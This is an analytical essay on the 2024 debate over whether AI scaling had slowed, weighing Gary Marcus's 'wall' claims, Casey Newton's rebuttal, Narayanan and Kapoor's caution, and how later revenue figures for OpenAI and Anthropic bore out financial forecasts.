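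Marcus described the experiment behind this view to Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the training had not taught the networks what to do with a final 1. Marcus concluded that such networks interpolate well between their examples but extrapolate badly beyond them. If the same is true of language models, more data widens the range of inputs they can handle without teaching them the underlying rule.

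A month after the essay, he explained more plainly what he meant by the wall. In tweets preserved on a wiki page titled *Gary Marcus*, he complained that an image generator could not reliably draw a red cube and a blue cube as described. He wrote that "compositionality *is* the wall". Compositionality here is the ability to work out the meaning of a phrase from its parts. He granted that AI was progressing in many other directions, so by the wall he meant a missing ability rather than an end to improvement.

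### The test scores of April 2024

Two years later, Marcus looked for a slowdown in test scores. The business professor Ethan Mollick had written that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus checked the study behind this figure and found that it measured efficiency rather than ability, and the sentence he quoted from the study supports him. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months.

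Marcus then made his own graphs. On MMLU, accuracy jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but it rose little from GPT-4 to the latest GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released thirteen months later. Marcus acknowledged that scores near the top of a scale have little room to rise, which statisticians call restriction of range, and he thought the practical ceiling on MMLU might be about 95%.

So he added a test on which models still had plenty of room to improve, the New York Times word puzzle Connections. He estimated that bright people would get 90% or more, and no model came close. Scores again rose sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, then modestly from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. He also noted that five to seven recent models were about as good as GPT-4 and none was clearly ahead.

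The Connections scores resolve the worry about a ceiling. But neither graph shows how much compute went into each model, so the graphs support the pretraining claim only if GPT-4 Turbo came from a much larger training run than GPT-4. Marcus had "always suspected" that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, but he gave no evidence. Thirteen months was also a short wait for a successor. GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3, according to Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024).

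Marcus concluded tentatively that the wall he had warned about "may finally be approaching". Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* that Marcus's argument had contributed to his own similar prediction in June.

### The post of November 9

By November Marcus no longer sounded tentative. In *CONFIRMED* he wrote that scaling was running out and that the truth was finally emerging. He relied on Andreessen's podcast, his own April post, and an X post by Amir Efrati that Marcus said had appeared "just a few moments ago". Efrati, one of the three reporters who wrote The Information's story, had posted that Orion showed how GPT improvements were "slowing down". Marcus did not quote the story, so his readers did not learn that Orion was still better than OpenAI's earlier models.

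Andreessen had said that buying more chips no longer brought the same improvement, and Marcus translated this as "VC-ese for 'deep learning is hitting a wall'". Marcus then argued that hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, had no principled solution. He reasoned that language models work only with the statistics of language and have no explicit record of facts or tools for reasoning about them. This argument about how the models are built may be right, but the remarks he quoted from Andreessen and Efrati could not confirm it because they don't mention hallucinations.

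Marcus argued that the high valuations of companies like OpenAI and Microsoft depended largely on the belief that continued scaling would turn language models into AGI, which he called a fantasy. Training gets more expensive with scale, but rivals reach about the same level of performance, so none has a lasting advantage and price wars keep revenue low. Once everyone realized this, he wrote, the bubble "may burst quickly", and even the chipmaker Nvidia might suffer. The news about Orion supports only part of this argument. If scaling stopped producing better models, companies could still earn money from the ones they had, provided enough customers found them useful.

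The rest of the post is about how people had treated Marcus. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Meta, had made fun of him or his title. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes some of the mockery, including Altman's wish for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic" and LeCun's joke that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either.

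Marcus also complained that the media had mostly listened to people with money and vested interests, with exceptions such as the journalist Ezra Klein. Futurism, AFP and CNN all quoted him in the following two weeks, so his complaint fits the earlier coverage better than the coverage of the wall. He also wrote that the United States had put nearly all its investment into language models, and worried that a rival country that backed other approaches could overtake it.

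The next day, in *An AI rumor you won't want to miss*, Marcus was more careful, writing that he strongly suspected diminishing returns rather than that they were "confirmed". A researcher who runs an algorithmic trading firm had tweeted about similar trouble at a second major company, and Marcus passed this on as "obviously just a rumor". Three days later, Bloomberg reported similar trouble at both Google and Anthropic.

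This post also contains the best short statement of his case. He wrote that scaling laws were generalizations that held while there was enough fresh data and compute. He added that nobody had ever given a principled argument that scaling would solve hallucinations, reasoning or unusual cases in the open world.

Marcus could soon cite a more prominent figure, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. At the company's Ignite conference, Nadella said that scaling laws were "not physical laws" but empirical observations, like Moore's law, and he welcomed some skepticism. Marcus had written something very similar in 2022. (Marcus later dated the speech to December, but New Savanna's *Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?* (2024), a blog post that supported Marcus's view, discussed it on November 23.) Nadella shared Marcus's view of what scaling laws are, but he did not say that language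 models had reached a limit, and he presented inference scaling as the next thing to pursue.

In early December Marcus added Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to his list. The site Mind Matters quotes Marcus's post "Which CEO will be the last to see it?", which responded to Pichai's remark that gains were getting harder to achieve.

Marcus sometimes claimed more credit than he was due. He told Hoffmann that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in his 2022 essay. But he had quoted François Chollet's "diminishing returns territory" at the top of his 2018 paper, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the phrase in 2020.

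### The other critics

Marcus named Melanie Mitchell, Subbarao Kambhampati, Emily Bender and Davis as others who had long stressed that language models have "principled limits". Writers often group Chollet and LeCun with them. They all criticize the idea that scaling is enough, but they do not share one theory.

In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley (2024), an educator and self-described skeptic, sorted the critics by what they believe. He grouped Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, with Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, and Chollet, who had recently left Google. By his summary, these scientists think that language models match patterns well but are relatively poor at reasoning, forming abstractions and solving new kinds of problem. Most of them doubt that more data and compute alone will produce AGI, though many are fairly hopeful about other methods. This claim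 about limits is separate from Chollet's 2017 remark about diminishing returns, which was about progress.

Davis was closest to Marcus, since the two had tested GPT-3 together. In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, they wrote that the model had trouble reasoning about causes, physical objects and people's minds.

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is known for calling language models "stochastic parrots" in a paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru and others. Marcus summarizes the phrase as "repeating a lot, understanding little". Riley grouped her with Gebru and others whose main concern is the power of the companies that build AI and the people it harms. Models can do harm whether or not they are improving quickly, so the November reports matter little to this criticism.

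LeCun can consistently criticize language models and defend deep learning, because language models are only one use of it. He mocked the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, but according to Marcus he has also said that language models "suck". Riley places him close to the scientific skeptics because he thinks AGI may come through breakthroughs elsewhere in AI. LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and he had also joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a Nature article that, as Marcus describes it, called for replacing symbol manipulation outright. If language models stall, LeCun can claim as much support as Marcus, and the stall would not show that symbol manipulation is the solution.

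Neither Marcus nor Riley quotes any of these six as saying that the November reports had proved them right. Marcus made that claim for himself, and some others agreed, including New Savanna and Stanford University's natural language processing group. In February 2025 the Stanford group called OpenAI's new plans the "final admission" that simply scaling up was no longer working as a route to AGI.

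### From a slowdown to a limit

In the skeptics' view, the reports shifted the burden of proof to AI companies, even without proving that language models cannot reason. The companies had promised that scaling would lead to AGI, but Marcus argued that they had only a trend to go on. Nobody had explained why lower prediction error should eventually lead to reliable reasoning. If the trend was faltering, so was the main reason to believe the promise, and the errors that critics had been listing for years were still there.

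This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the reports proved the skeptics right. The limits claim is that certain errors will persist however large the models become, which leaves open how fast models will improve in the meantime. The November sources mostly described smaller gains and named a shortage of data as one cause. Such a shortage would slow pretraining whether or not the limits claim is true. Marcus himself told Booth that a slowdown could reflect the limits of deep learning or simply that "there's not enough fresh data anymore".

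Orion's failures on unfamiliar coding questions fit his theory better than the other details do, since a system that interpolates well and extrapolates badly would be expected to fail there. But Bloomberg's sources partly blamed a lack of coding data. Testing which explanation was right would require training the model on more code and then giving it problems that were still unfamiliar. The reports described no such test. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, a response from the European think tank CFG, also pointed out that the reports concerned one stage of a larger process.

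The 2022 essay makes the inference even harder to draw. A year after it appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4, which Marcus agrees was vastly better than GPT-3. Readers who took the essay's title as a forecast that progress would stop therefore had reason to think it was wrong.

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus replied in March 2024 that the progress was "obvious and immense", but that his 2022 essay was about obstacles to general intelligence. He went through the essay almost line by line and marked most of its statements "still true". He wrote that no radiologist had lost a job to deep learning, despite Hinton's 2016 prediction, and that models still made stupid errors and produced misinformation. He said he would update the examples and slightly soften the title to make clear that progress in some directions is not progress in all.

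This defense is consistent, but if the big jump to GPT-4 does not count against the essay because the essay was not about the speed of progress, then the small jump to Orion cannot count in its favor either. The reports can support only the essay's other suggestion, that scaling might already have been bringing diminishing returns. On that point Marcus was right about the direction but early by more than two years. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, published in December 2024, he described 2019 to 2022, the period in which he had published the essay, as one of "reliable, rapid progress". He told Booth that he had not known exactly when the wall would come.

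### The dispute with Casey Newton

Newton had accepted in November that the reports about scaling were accurate. On December 5, in the Platformer essay *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he attacked the conclusions skeptics drew from them. He wrote that critics who work in the field tend to think AI is "real and dangerous", while many outside it think AI "is fake and sucks".

According to Newton, the outsiders reasoned that language models predict text without understanding it, that scaling has begun to bring diminishing returns, and that these limits are permanent, so the industry will probably never recover its investment. He associated this view with Marcus, though he conceded that Marcus did not quite say that AI was fake.

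He countered it by citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, and a list of uses, including one at a bank that claimed to have halved its customers' losses to scams. He wrote that skeptics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while the people building it raised the limit of what it could do.

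Users and spending are evidence that AI is useful and that investors expect it to be profitable. They don't bear much on the claim about AI's limits, because millions of people can make good use of a tool that reasons unreliably. Newton's more relevant argument was that GPT-4 correctly answered all the prompts Marcus had once used to expose errors in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The blogger Scott Alexander had made the same objection in 2022, observing that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists were quickly fixed in later models. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus granted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had probably risen, but he did not believe the underlying problem had gone away.

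Marcus gave Newton a similar answer by email. He suggested that developers had trained newer models on the examples he published, and that the models still missed "slight variations". After Newton's essay came out, Marcus repeated the point in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He wrote that a model may get one question right and still fail on the general class of question, and that nobody had robustly solved any of the weaknesses he and Davis had described in 2020.

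New questions can test that distinction. Marcus's best evidence was an October 2024 paper by six Apple researchers. He told Hoffmann it showed that models work well close to their training data and break down far from it. But in his replies to Newton, he did not compare how often GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed on new variations, so readers could not tell whether the general weakness was shrinking as the models grew.

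Marcus also said that Newton had misrepresented him. He believed that AGI would come, though not soon, and that language models would remain as one tool among many. He agreed with Newton that governments should prepare for dangerous AI now, even if there was only a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns.

Newton published a follow-up in Platformer, *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, and by others' accounts he stood by his two camps. In his second reply, Marcus said that no skeptic had ever claimed that gains had stopped altogether. He then explained "diminishing returns" in one passage as current gains being smaller than those of 2020 to 2022, and in another as the claim that the scaling laws "no longer hold". The 2020 curve already predicts smaller gains. Showing that the scaling laws had broken would require measured losses above that curve, and Marcus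 offered none.

Marcus's own new evidence was that a score on the benchmark LiveBench had risen only from 34.3 to 35.1 between Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2. That is a small gain on a test with plenty of room for improvement, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and Marcus did not say whether the newer one had used more compute. In the same post he admitted that language models had beaten Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, sooner than he had expected.

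Other writers objected mainly to the division into two camps. Riley thought "fake and sucks" roughly fitted only one of his groups, writers such as Ed Zitron who attack the technology industry and its business model. In a blog post about Riley's essay, Willison agreed that he belonged among the "technical" skeptics, who study how models work and where they fail.

The technology critic Paris Marx recalled that Newton had regretted keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Marx sided with Marcus against Newton but called AGI little more than a science-fiction dream. That claim is stronger than Marcus's, since Marcus expects people to build AGI by other means. In 2025, Read looked back on Newton's essay in *The AI backlash backlash* and treated it as an early sign of a reaction against AI's critics.

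David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, gave the most balanced reply. His *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* granted that GPT-4 was far better than GPT-2 and that skeptics had been slow to admit it. But he argued that AI's promoters had made bad predictions too, such as that hallucinations would soon disappear and that GPT-5 would arrive by the summer of 2024. Marcus had said that the techniques behind GPT-4 would bring smaller returns as they scaled, while Altman insisted on the opposite. Now GPT-5 was late and OpenAI was promoting o1 instead. "Point goes to Marcus, I think," Karpf wrote. He was crediting Marcus's forecast about scaling, the part of Marcus's case that the November reports could support.

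## Two other readings: only pretraining had slowed, or nobody could yet tell

Karpf's verdict left open what slower pretraining would mean for AI as a whole. Some writers accepted that pretraining had slowed but expected other methods to keep models improving. Others thought there was too little evidence to tell whether pretraining had reached a limit.

On November 12, the day after the Reuters story, Lovely distinguished a plateau in pretraining from a wall for deep learning. He had forecast in June that the jump to the next generation of models would be small, so he was not defending a prediction of rapid progress. The blog Strange Loop Canon drew the same distinction, and allowed that the tests used to measure AI might have hit a wall too.

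### Several ways to improve a model

Pretraining alone does not produce a useful assistant. CFG pointed out in its essay that developers add several rounds of post-training, which also repair weaknesses left by pretraining. For instance, pretraining text contains few good examples of reasoning and planning, so developers now teach those skills through reinforcement learning. CFG credited this work with rapid progress in software engineering. It also cited Amodei's prediction that post-training might soon use more compute than pretraining. If he was right, a slowdown in pretraining would affect a shrinking share of developers' work.

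CFG described a further benefit of models like o1. A model that reasons for longer solves more problems, and its correct answers make later reinforcement learning easier. It can also help check other models' answers. With reliable automatic checking, developers might use a general form of self-play, the method by which programs became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against themselves.

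The best evidence for this view in November 2024 was o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released. According to Time, people at OpenAI reportedly called it "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests that the underlying model was about as large as GPT-4. It beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, on several benchmarks but did worse on others. OpenAI had therefore made a better model for some purposes without a much larger pretraining run.

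Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Time that high-quality data was especially scarce in mathematics and reasoning. He thought scaling alone might no longer be enough, but he didn't expect overall progress to slow. "At every order of magnitude scale up, different innovations have to be found," he said. On this account, the trouble in 2024 was the latest case of a problem developers face every time they make models much larger. Amodei similarly argued that critics had raised objections at every stage of scaling, and that scaling had continued anyway. That history is a reason to doubt confident announcements of a limit, but it doesn't prove that developers will overcome any particular obstacle.

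Sevilla, Erdil's director, gave two reasons why insiders might be disappointed even if nothing had gone wrong. One was a lack of chips. He estimated that compute had grown about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, somewhat more than Forethought's figure of 70. Another hundredfold increase would take up to a million GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Elon Musk's new supercomputer in Memphis, the largest of its kind, had only 100,000. The other reason was high expectations. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Sevilla got the impression that they had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then, so a model that performed exactly as the scaling law predicted could still have disappointed them.

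CFG compared AI with the car industry of about fifteen years earlier, when progress on cleaner combustion engines was slowing but the first hybrid and electric cars were reaching the market. The comparison shows that an industry can keep improving after one technology slows, though not that reasoning models would turn out as well as electric cars did. CFG itself wrote that the change made it harder to predict how fast AI would progress and might widen the gaps between companies.

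### The price of longer answers

Lovely doubted that inference scaling would be affordable. He pointed out that OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis of its o1 chart, so readers couldn't tell what a given accuracy cost. A system that could outperform human experts but cost $1 billion for a day's work, he wrote, would not set off the rapid, self-reinforcing progress many people expect from AGI.

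The early prices were not encouraging. OpenAI charged developers $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, six times the price of GPT-4o. Longer reasoning also produces more tokens, so if an answer took ten times as many, it would cost sixty times as much.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had given a much more hopeful example at a TED conference in October. He said letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But poker, unlike most work, has fixed rules and a clear way to score the result.

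Lovely also thought the two kinds of scaling might depend on each other. A more capable pretrained model could need less reasoning to solve a problem, but a larger model costs more for every token it produces. He could not say which effect would be stronger. If pretraining had plateaued, developers might have models only slightly more capable than existing ones and would have to pay for longer reasoning instead. This weakens the view that other methods can simply replace pretraining, since some may work less well without it.

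Lovely thought the first AI systems able to do advanced scientific research might cost more than the human researchers they replaced. But the cost of running models had fallen nearly a thousandfold in less than two years, and another fall of that size would more than cancel the sixtyfold increase in the example above. He concluded that he would not bet against further improvement, though he expected it to be slower than in the previous dozen years, which is a mild form of the progress claim.

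In December, Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, shifted the argument from capability to usefulness. She had asked researchers in universities and companies about The Information's story. They generally said that AI's impact would probably grow over the next few years whether or not scaling was slowing, because people had not yet found or built many of the valuable uses for existing systems. This addresses the claim about cost, since companies might still earn back their investment, but not the claim about progress.

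Piper criticized the skeptics, many of whom she said had "predicted 20 of the last two AI slowdowns". But she wrote that the new models OpenAI announced soon after the reports did not prove The Information wrong. They were better than ever, but nobody could easily say how much of the gain came from scale. She also wrote that AI would "definitely" transform the world even if nobody ever trained a larger model, because existing systems could already do a lot of valuable work. That makes a transformation possible but does not guarantee one.

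### Did Claude 3.5 Opus fail?

Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus became a test case because the research firm SemiAnalysis contradicted Bloomberg about it. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws* on December 11 that Anthropic had finished training the model and that the model had performed well, "scaling appropriately". They said Anthropic kept it for internal use and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

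A large model can help train a smaller one by writing synthetic training data and by scoring the smaller model's answers so that training favors the better ones. Customers then get some of the larger model's ability at close to the smaller model's price. Patel and colleagues asked why Anthropic would sell the expensive model when it could sell an improved Sonnet.

If this happened, the public got the benefits of a larger pretraining run through a smaller model. Comparisons of released models, like the ones Marcus made in April, would understate what scaling had achieved.

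Patel and colleagues cited no source for their account of Opus, not even an anonymous one, and gave no test scores. Bloomberg had at least said how many anonymous people it was relying on. SemiAnalysis also promised to correct the story of Orion's "failure", but reserved that part for paying subscribers.

The two accounts conflict on whether Opus was as capable as a model of its size should be. They agree about the business decision more than the tone of the SemiAnalysis article suggests, because in both the model was expensive to run for what it offered customers.

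In January 2025, Amodei seemed to deny the SemiAnalysis account when he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in any part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial that Anthropic had used data from Opus 3.5.

Amodei's denial may not have covered the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Patel and colleagues were writing about, the upgraded one released in October 2024. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, which means between late January and late April 2024. Those dates fit the original version, released in June. He also had a reason to stress how cheaply Anthropic had trained Sonnet, since he was arguing that the Chinese company DeepSeek had not achieved an extraordinary saving.

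In the same essay, he mentioned that AI companies sometimes use their chips to train larger models that are "not yet ready" or that need more than one attempt, but he did not name Opus. The public evidence about the model therefore consisted of one anonymous person's judgment, an unsourced contradiction, and a denial that may concern a different version of Sonnet.

Patel and colleagues also argued that companies' spending was a sign that the people making the decisions still believed in scaling. Amazon, for example, was preparing 400,000 chips for Anthropic at an estimated cost of $6.5 billion. Spending is harder to fake than optimism, but companies can use the same chips to train reasoning models and serve customers, so they might buy them even if they expected little from larger pretraining runs. The SemiAnalysis writers conceded that pretraining was getting harder as useful text ran short.

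### "Very little new information"

On December 18, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor published the most careful case for suspending judgment, in an essay with the same title as Piper's article, *Is AI progress slowing down?* They wrote that the mood had changed suddenly because of "very little new information" and that it was premature to declare model scaling dead.

They thought "scaling as usual" had ended with GPT-4-class models, because developers had already trained those models on most of the readily available data. Further scaling would need new ideas, and concluding that it was over would require evidence that developers had tried many such ideas and failed. One possibility was to train models on YouTube videos rather than on transcripts. Probably only Google could do this, and outsiders didn't know whether it had tried.

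The three authors offered three explanations for why opinion had changed when it did:

- GPT-4 had finished training more than two years earlier, so it was getting harder to believe that its successors were merely a little late.
- Once one company admits to problems, others find it easier to do the same.
- OpenAI's o1 let companies save face, because they could admit to trouble with larger models and say that they were switching to inference scaling.

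All three explanations concern what people were willing to believe or say, so they could account for reports about several companies appearing in the same week even if nothing had changed in the laboratories that month. But the second fits events poorly. OpenAI declined to comment on the reports, Altman denied there was a wall, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Time that the company had seen no "deviations from scaling laws". The people who described problems were mostly anonymous employees and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI. Pichai and Hassabis spoke more openly later, so the second explanation works better for individuals than for companies.

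Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor accepted that several laboratories had carried out larger training runs without releasing the resulting models. They listed some possible reasons:

- The run had technical problems. For example, training may have failed to converge, meaning that the model never settled into a good state, or the developer may have struggled to keep a run going across several data centers when hardware failed.
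- The model was not much better than GPT-4 and would have disappointed customers.
- The model was not much better than GPT-4, and the developer was still trying to improve it through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

A finished model that barely beats GPT-4 supports the pretraining claim, whether the developer shelves it or keeps refining it. A training run that breaks down reveals little about what a successful one would have achieved. A third possibility, from the SemiAnalysis account of Opus, is that the model is good but costs too much to serve. Reporters who knew only that a company had not released a model could not tell these cases apart.

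The authors were just as cautious about AI progress as a whole. They expected inference scaling to bring rapid gains in the short term, but mainly on tasks with clearly correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. They were less hopeful about writing and translation. If a model hasn't learned a language's idioms, more computation at inference won't supply them. So two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether progress had slowed if they cared about different tasks.

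Scott Singer, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Time he doubted that a few months was long enough to judge, and said that a plateau could be followed by "extremely rapid gains".

### Whether to believe insiders

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor also asked why people had believed for so long that scaling would continue when the obstacles were obvious. They blamed journalists and others for deferring to industry leaders, who had promised several more years of scaling. They thought those leaders had a poor forecasting record because they had been too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade. Willison admired the whole essay and called this section "delightfully spicy".

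They considered two reasons to trust insiders more than other people. Insiders know how unreleased models perform, but the authors thought this put them ahead by a few months at most, because several companies are close to the front and some publish their models. A lead of a few months matters little in a three-year forecast. Insiders also have technical expertise, but so do academics, and forecasting AI depends at least as much on business and social conditions.

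The authors weighed this against the insiders' commercial interests, using Sutskever as their example. At OpenAI, which needed to raise money, he had an incentive to promote scaling. Now he had to persuade investors that Safe Superintelligence could compete with much richer companies. "Perhaps that is why", they wrote, he was talking about the shortage of pretraining data as if it were a discovery. In November, Lovely and Time had pointed out the same interest.

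The argument is a problem for anyone who relies on the November reports, because their sources were insiders too. If readers ignored everything insiders said, they would lose the best evidence for a slowdown along with the promises of progress. Narayanan and his co-authors avoided this by limiting their advice to predictions. An employee who has tested Orion can describe how it performed without forecasting anything. Insiders' lead of a few months over the public is also enough for that purpose, since OpenAI released the model three months later.

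Some of these sources may also have spoken against their own interests. An OpenAI employee who tells a reporter that the next big model is disappointing risks their job and perhaps the value of their shares in the company, which makes the statement more believable than praise would be. But anonymity hides other motives. The employee might work on a competing project or want to lower expectations before a launch. If o1 had made it easier to admit problems, as the authors thought, such statements also carried less risk than a year earlier.

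Sutskever's new position gave him a reason to say that pretraining had plateaued even if it hadn't, so his word alone should count for little. But the claim may still be true, and those who question his motives had themselves long warned that data was running short. Hassabis had also spoken of diminishing returns, and his statement is better evidence than Sutskever's because he ran a rich laboratory that had nothing obvious to gain from bad news about scaling.

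By the same standard, Anthropic's denial deserves little weight. Amodei had said that if the company could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". Marcus also had an interest in the answer, because he had spent more than two years defending his essay about the wall.

### The same authors in June

Six months earlier, two of the three authors had criticized the opposite view, that scaling would continue for many more orders of magnitude. They did so in *AI scaling myths*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil on June 27, 2024, and subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when."

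Their main argument was that scaling laws predict only perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.67 gives about 14. Users care whether a larger model can do something new, not about its perplexity, and the authors knew of no regularity that predicted when new abilities would appear. A model could therefore follow the scaling law and still disappoint the people who tested it.

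They also argued that trends end without warning. Their example was processor clock speeds, which rose for decades until manufacturers decided in the 2000s that going faster was too expensive and mostly pointless. Patel and colleagues later used the same example to make the opposite point, because computers kept improving after clock speeds stalled, partly through chips with several processors working in parallel. Both points are sound, since one measure of progress can stop suddenly while the technology as a whole keeps advancing. People who thought only pretraining had slowed believed this was true of AI.

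In the June essay, the authors were as uncertain about how long the trend would last as they were in December. They wrote that language models might have "a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left", or "we may already be ...". They changed their emphasis because the prevailing mistake had changed. In December they said that they had earlier cautioned against hype about scaling and now had to caution against too much pessimism.

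The two essays differ somewhat on data. In June Narayanan and Kapoor argued that YouTube transcripts would not be a major new source, because most of the site's 150 billion minutes of video had little usable speech. They estimated that the transcripts would contain far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. In December they wondered whether the videos themselves might help. The positions are compatible, since video contains information that transcripts leave out, but by December they were more open to the possibility that new data would help.

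In June they had also anticipated a possible reason for withholding Opus. They thought the market was pushing developers toward smaller models, and used prices as a rough guide to size. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus, yet the cheaper models were at least as good. Whether to keep making models larger was therefore "ultimately a business decision". Their December list omitted this reason, although it fits the SemiAnalysis account well.

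In June they saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI, so they agreed with Marcus about the limits of scaling but declined to say whether pretraining had reached its limit.

### Evidence that would have settled the matter

In December 2024, a few kinds of evidence could have shown whether progress from pretraining had slowed and whether other methods could make up for the slowdown.

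| Evidence | What it could have shown |
|---|---|
| The losses of Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus beside the predicted curves, with the compute and data used | Results on the curve would point to excessive expectations, and results above it to a real shortfall in pretraining |
| Records of the unreleased training runs | Whether the runs broke down or produced finished models that disappointed |
| The same post-training applied to a smaller and a larger pretrained model | How much a larger pretraining run still added |
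| Scores and costs of reasoning models on many kinds of task | Whether inference scaling could replace the lost gains, where, and at what price |

Outsiders could gather the last kind of evidence as companies released more reasoning models. The laboratories held the rest and had competitive reasons to keep it private, but they could have disclosed some of it without revealing how they trained their models. OpenAI had already published a comparison of GPT-4's predicted and actual losses, and a similar graph for Orion would have resolved much of the question.

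## What commentators predicted, and how it turned out

In December 2024, outsiders lacked the records they needed to judge whether pretraining had slowed. They could still make predictions, and the outcomes of some are now known.

Much of what people said that winter described the present, including Altman's "There is no wall," Marcus's announcement that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns, and LeCun's opinion that they "suck." Other statements were about the future but were too vague to check. The Advisor Perspectives column called AI progress "almost certain to slow, possibly to a crawl," but set no date and no measure of progress. Predictions that something "may" or "might" happen are also hard to prove wrong.

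*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes forecasts that can be proved wrong. It covers five kinds of task, including game play, logistics and mathematics. For each, it gives one thing AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and something harder with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, so readers can tell whether the forecasts were too cautious or too confident.

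### Marcus's financial forecasts

In his post of November 9, 2024, Marcus predicted that language models "will become a commodity", that price wars "will keep revenue low", and that "profits will be elusive". He wrote more tentatively that the bubble "may burst quickly" once everyone realized this and that Nvidia "might take a hit". He gave no deadline for any of these predictions.

The forecast of low revenue was wrong. OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, which takes its figures from documents that the critic Ed Zitron obtained. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024 and roughly $4.6 billion in 2025. The best figures for 2026 are in Financial Express's *Anthropic revised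 S-1* (2026), which describes Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator, and Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, which reports on documents OpenAI had shown investors.

| Period | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7bn | –$8.8bn | $0.4bn | – |
| 2025 | $13.1bn | –$20.9bn | about $4.6bn | worse than –$8bn |
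| April–June 2026 | about $6.7bn | –$10.1bn | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn |
| July–September 2026 | $10bn | –$10.9bn | $17.0bn | –$0.6bn |

In the third quarter of 2026 the two companies together took in about $27 billion, more than six times their combined revenue for all of 2024. The annual "run rates" that companies quote, which project a year's revenue from recent results, warrant more caution. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a run rate of about $50 billion in October, about $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

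Marcus was right about the price war. Jin reported that OpenAI had cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI priced its new GPT-6.1 Terra 50% below two of its other models. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* describes how some developers have switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to save money. Gwern's *February 2026 News* (2026) also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues on the falling cost of running AI models.

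He wrongly expected low prices to mean low revenue. If a company halves its prices and its revenue quadruples, its customers are buying eight times as much.

The evidence on whether models have become a commodity is mixed. OpenAI's price cuts and the switch to open-weight models are consistent with a commodity market, where buyers choose the cheapest product because they don't care who makes it. Anthropic's results so far are not. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times what they had spent before. People familiar with its presentation to investors told Bloomberg that its gross margin was 85%, far more than sellers of a commodity usually earn. But Marcus had also written that no company had a "moat", a lasting advantage over its rivals, and Anthropic's rise past OpenAI, despite OpenAI's early lead, supports him on that point.

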